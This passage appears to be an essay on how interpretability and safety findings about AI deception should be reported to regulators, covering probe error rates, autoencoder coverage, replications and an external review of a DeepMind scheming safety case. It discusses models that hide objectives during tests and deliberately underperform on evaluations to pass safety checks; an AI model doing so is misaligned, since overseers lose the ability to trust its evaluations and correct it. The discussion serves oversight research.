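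Their checklist also asks researchers to list the alternative explanations they haven't ruled out. For example, a probe that seems to detect a concept might be responding to text length. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, go further and want anyone who makes a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false.

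Suppose researchers report a "deception circuit", a group of components that is active when a model lies, and find that switching it off makes lying rarer. The group might be specific to deception, or it might help the model write anything it represents as untrue, including fiction. The researchers could test the second explanation by asking the model for short stories. If the group is just as active then, "deception circuit" is the wrong name, and an alarm based on it would also go off when the model writes fiction. If they didn't run that test, the report should say so.

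Lin and Liu argue that a good score on a test of an explanation is no substitute for stating the explanation's assumptions, since a rival explanation might score just as well. They checked ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on its assumptions, and that five treated a good score as support for a causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves, and one person did the coding. They also report finding no assumptions section in another 30 papers, but the coders had only the titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to show whether a paper had one.

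A team that reports finding no deception feature with a sparse autoencoder should state which autoencoder sizes it tried, because it might have found one with another autoencoder. When researchers compared a larger autoencoder with a smaller one trained on the same model, about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller. This casts doubt on an assumption that users of sparse autoencoders often make, that the features belong to the model and are not just one of many ways of dividing up its activity.

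### Failed replications and behavioural tests

A later test can also undermine a finding that a regulator has already read. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, complain that much of the best checking happens in forum comments, Twitter threads and chat servers, where outsiders won't find it and it may disappear. In one of their examples, a researcher used a different method to retest a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The result appeared as a comment under a blog post.

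One proposal is a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time. It would link each claim to the assumptions and experiments it depends on, and warn people following the claim if one of those turned out to be false. This could help an official who had relied on a report about deception if somebody showed a year later that the method missed most planted circuits. The official would otherwise be unlikely to hear about it.

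Lan's team give an invented example of a fault an audit might catch. A study of a medical model that labels patients as urgent credits certain parts of the model because activating them raises the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose that probability rises from 20% to 30%, but the probability of "not urgent" also rises from 40% to 60% because other words have become less likely. "Not urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent", so these parts haven't helped the model choose between the two. An auditor who could see only the published summary would miss this fault.

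Lan and colleagues respond to the objection that the field is too young for standards. They say that they want minimal guidelines that anyone can revise, and that passing a checklist would not prove a study right. They admit that the platform has no active users yet.

Barez and colleagues would also pair every finding about a model's internals with tests of its behaviour, including tests by people trying to make it misbehave. Suppose that behavioural tests catch half of all models with a deception circuit, again with no false alarms, and are equally likely to catch those the internal search missed. If neither method finds anything, the probability of a circuit falls from 7.8% to 4.1%. Raising the team's coverage from 30% to 75% instead would reduce the probability by about as much.

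The calculation holds only if the two methods miss different models. Seth and Sankarapu explain that they might not, because a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same results as a model that never had one. If a model hid its objective that well, the behavioural tests would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 7.8%.

They propose letting outside evaluators run some tests of a model's internals before a company releases it. They call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim, though a fragile claim may still be true. As evidence for internal tests, they cite probes that caught 95–99% of a model's deceptive responses in test scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These figures are impressive, but a report should also include an estimate of how common deception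 is likely to be in practice. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probe will flag nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones, so roughly nine flags in ten would be wrong.

### Whether caution costs too much

A company that follows these rules may regret it. It will report that it didn't examine 70% of its model, and critics will quote that. A competitor that searched less and wrote "we found no deception circuit" will look safer.

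There isn't much evidence on how often this happens. The experiment on tone in AI explanations suggests that cautious explanations may lead people to check more without trusting much less, though its participants were volunteers judging moral stories, not officials comparing companies. Confident claims don't always persuade either. For example, the House of Lords committee wasn't convinced by the claim that the black box problem was solved.

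A company that leaves out its coverage would lose most of its advantage over competitors if a regulator required every company to report the figure, because the omission would be obvious. Voluntary rules probably won't achieve this, since companies with the lowest coverage have the most reason to ignore them.

People who pass on a finding also tend to leave out the caveats. Stating the limits in the same sentence as the finding may help, because a separate sentence is easy to drop. "In the 30% of the model that we examined, we found no deception circuit" is a little harder to misquote. Vague hedges are less useful. "Our results suggest that the model may be free of deception circuits" protects the company if something goes wrong but doesn't tell the reader how much of the model was examined.

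### Short statements for people who aren't experts

Most people affected by a model, and many legislators, will never read a paragraph about detection rates. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* for short, stable statements of principle in plain language. Explaining every output of a complex model may be impossible, so Abiri suggests that the organisation responsible for an important system could publish what the system is for, what it will not do and which factors usually matter. The organisation would keep the same terms from year to year, log each change with a reason, send people a short letter explaining any decision with serious consequences, and let them ask for a review. Researchers and watchdogs could follow links to the details.

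Abiri makes a good case that people need something they can learn and reuse. Someone who has to learn a new vocabulary with every model release will give up. Abiri also warns that unstructured disclosure can confuse people, and that documents seem to be only for show when they no longer match an organisation's practice.

A rule such as "This system must not deceive its users" can stand for ten years, whereas a finding about a circuit may be out of date after the next round of training. A report could state the rule once and add a dated finding about how well the current model follows it. The danger is that the two will be confused, because a promise such as "This system will not deceive you" sounds like a test result.

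Abiri also addresses a different problem from an overseer's. Legitimacy, in Abiri's sense, means that people accept power over them as rightful, and most of the research behind the proposal is about acceptance. People are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when they get an explanation they can follow. In a Chinese survey that Abiri cites, the outward forms of legality made policies seem more legitimate, including controversial ones such as censorship of online speech. Public rules and orderly documents can therefore reassure people whatever the system does. Abiri calls this risk "legitimacy-washing" and relies on appeals and independent review to limit it. That seems right, because a plain statement helps an overseer only if someone can show when it is false.

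Short statements don't have to be misleading. "We searched less than a third of the model for signs of deception and found none" is as easy to understand as "we found no deception circuit". The first statement leaves out the detection rate, so an auditor would need the longer version, just as someone checking a credit score needs the formula as well as the reason codes. But a legislator could still use the short version to work out what to ask next.

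### Theories that are useful but wrong

People who think a thermostat works like a valve still save fuel by turning it down at night, and a company may likewise care more about whether an explanation works than whether it is true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers shouldn't expect to find a single correct way of dividing a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. On this view, researchers should judge a description of a model by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the model's behaviour, and different descriptions will suit different purposes.

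This is a reasonable defence of having several explanations at once, since a description of an organ and a description of its cells can both be true, but it doesn't justify false explanations.

Joshi and colleagues answer the stronger claim, that usefulness is enough, with examples of methods that worked in one setting and failed in another. Probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text, and edits to facts stored in a model can fail when someone rephrases the question. They accept that an unexplained method may be fine for exploration if it works. For safety-critical uses, they think people also need to know when the method will stop working, and a wrong theory is a poor guide to that.

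Barez and colleagues ask for less in ordinary uses, where partial understanding combined with good behavioural safeguards may be enough. A company could then report only how well a tool performs: "This probe caught 97% of harmful requests in our tests on English text." Other people can check that result, and it involves no claim about how the model works. A claim that something is absent is much harder to defend on usefulness alone. An overseer wants to know about deception in the rare cases where it occurs, and a claim that is wrong in those cases is useless.

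### Tests on real overseers

Nobody seems to have tested any of these reporting rules on regulators, auditors or legislators. Joshi and colleagues and Lin and Liu studied how researchers write but did not examine how officials read their work. In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation scheme that would test whether people predict a model's behaviour better with an explanation than without one.

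The closest thing to a real test is an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. DeepMind argued that its model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its overseers) because evaluations showed that it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case did not justify its conclusion "in the strong form stated".

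The reviewers pointed out that a model might deliberately do badly on the tests, so the results show only the least it can do. A model aware enough to scheme would have the ability and a motive to do this, so the safety case assumed part of what it was trying to prove. The reviewers also found that the safety case included no argument that the tests covered all three of the abilities into which DeepMind's own paper divides awareness (knowing facts about language models, using those facts and seeking out new information).

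The reviewers could spot that gap because DeepMind had written down what it was looking for. If the company had written only that it found no sign of scheming, they would have had nothing to compare the tests with. But the case relied on tests of the model's behaviour, not on its internals, and no second group of reviewers read a vaguer version. The reviewers also knew enough about evaluations to consider that a model might fail on purpose, and an official with a two-page summary might not think of that.
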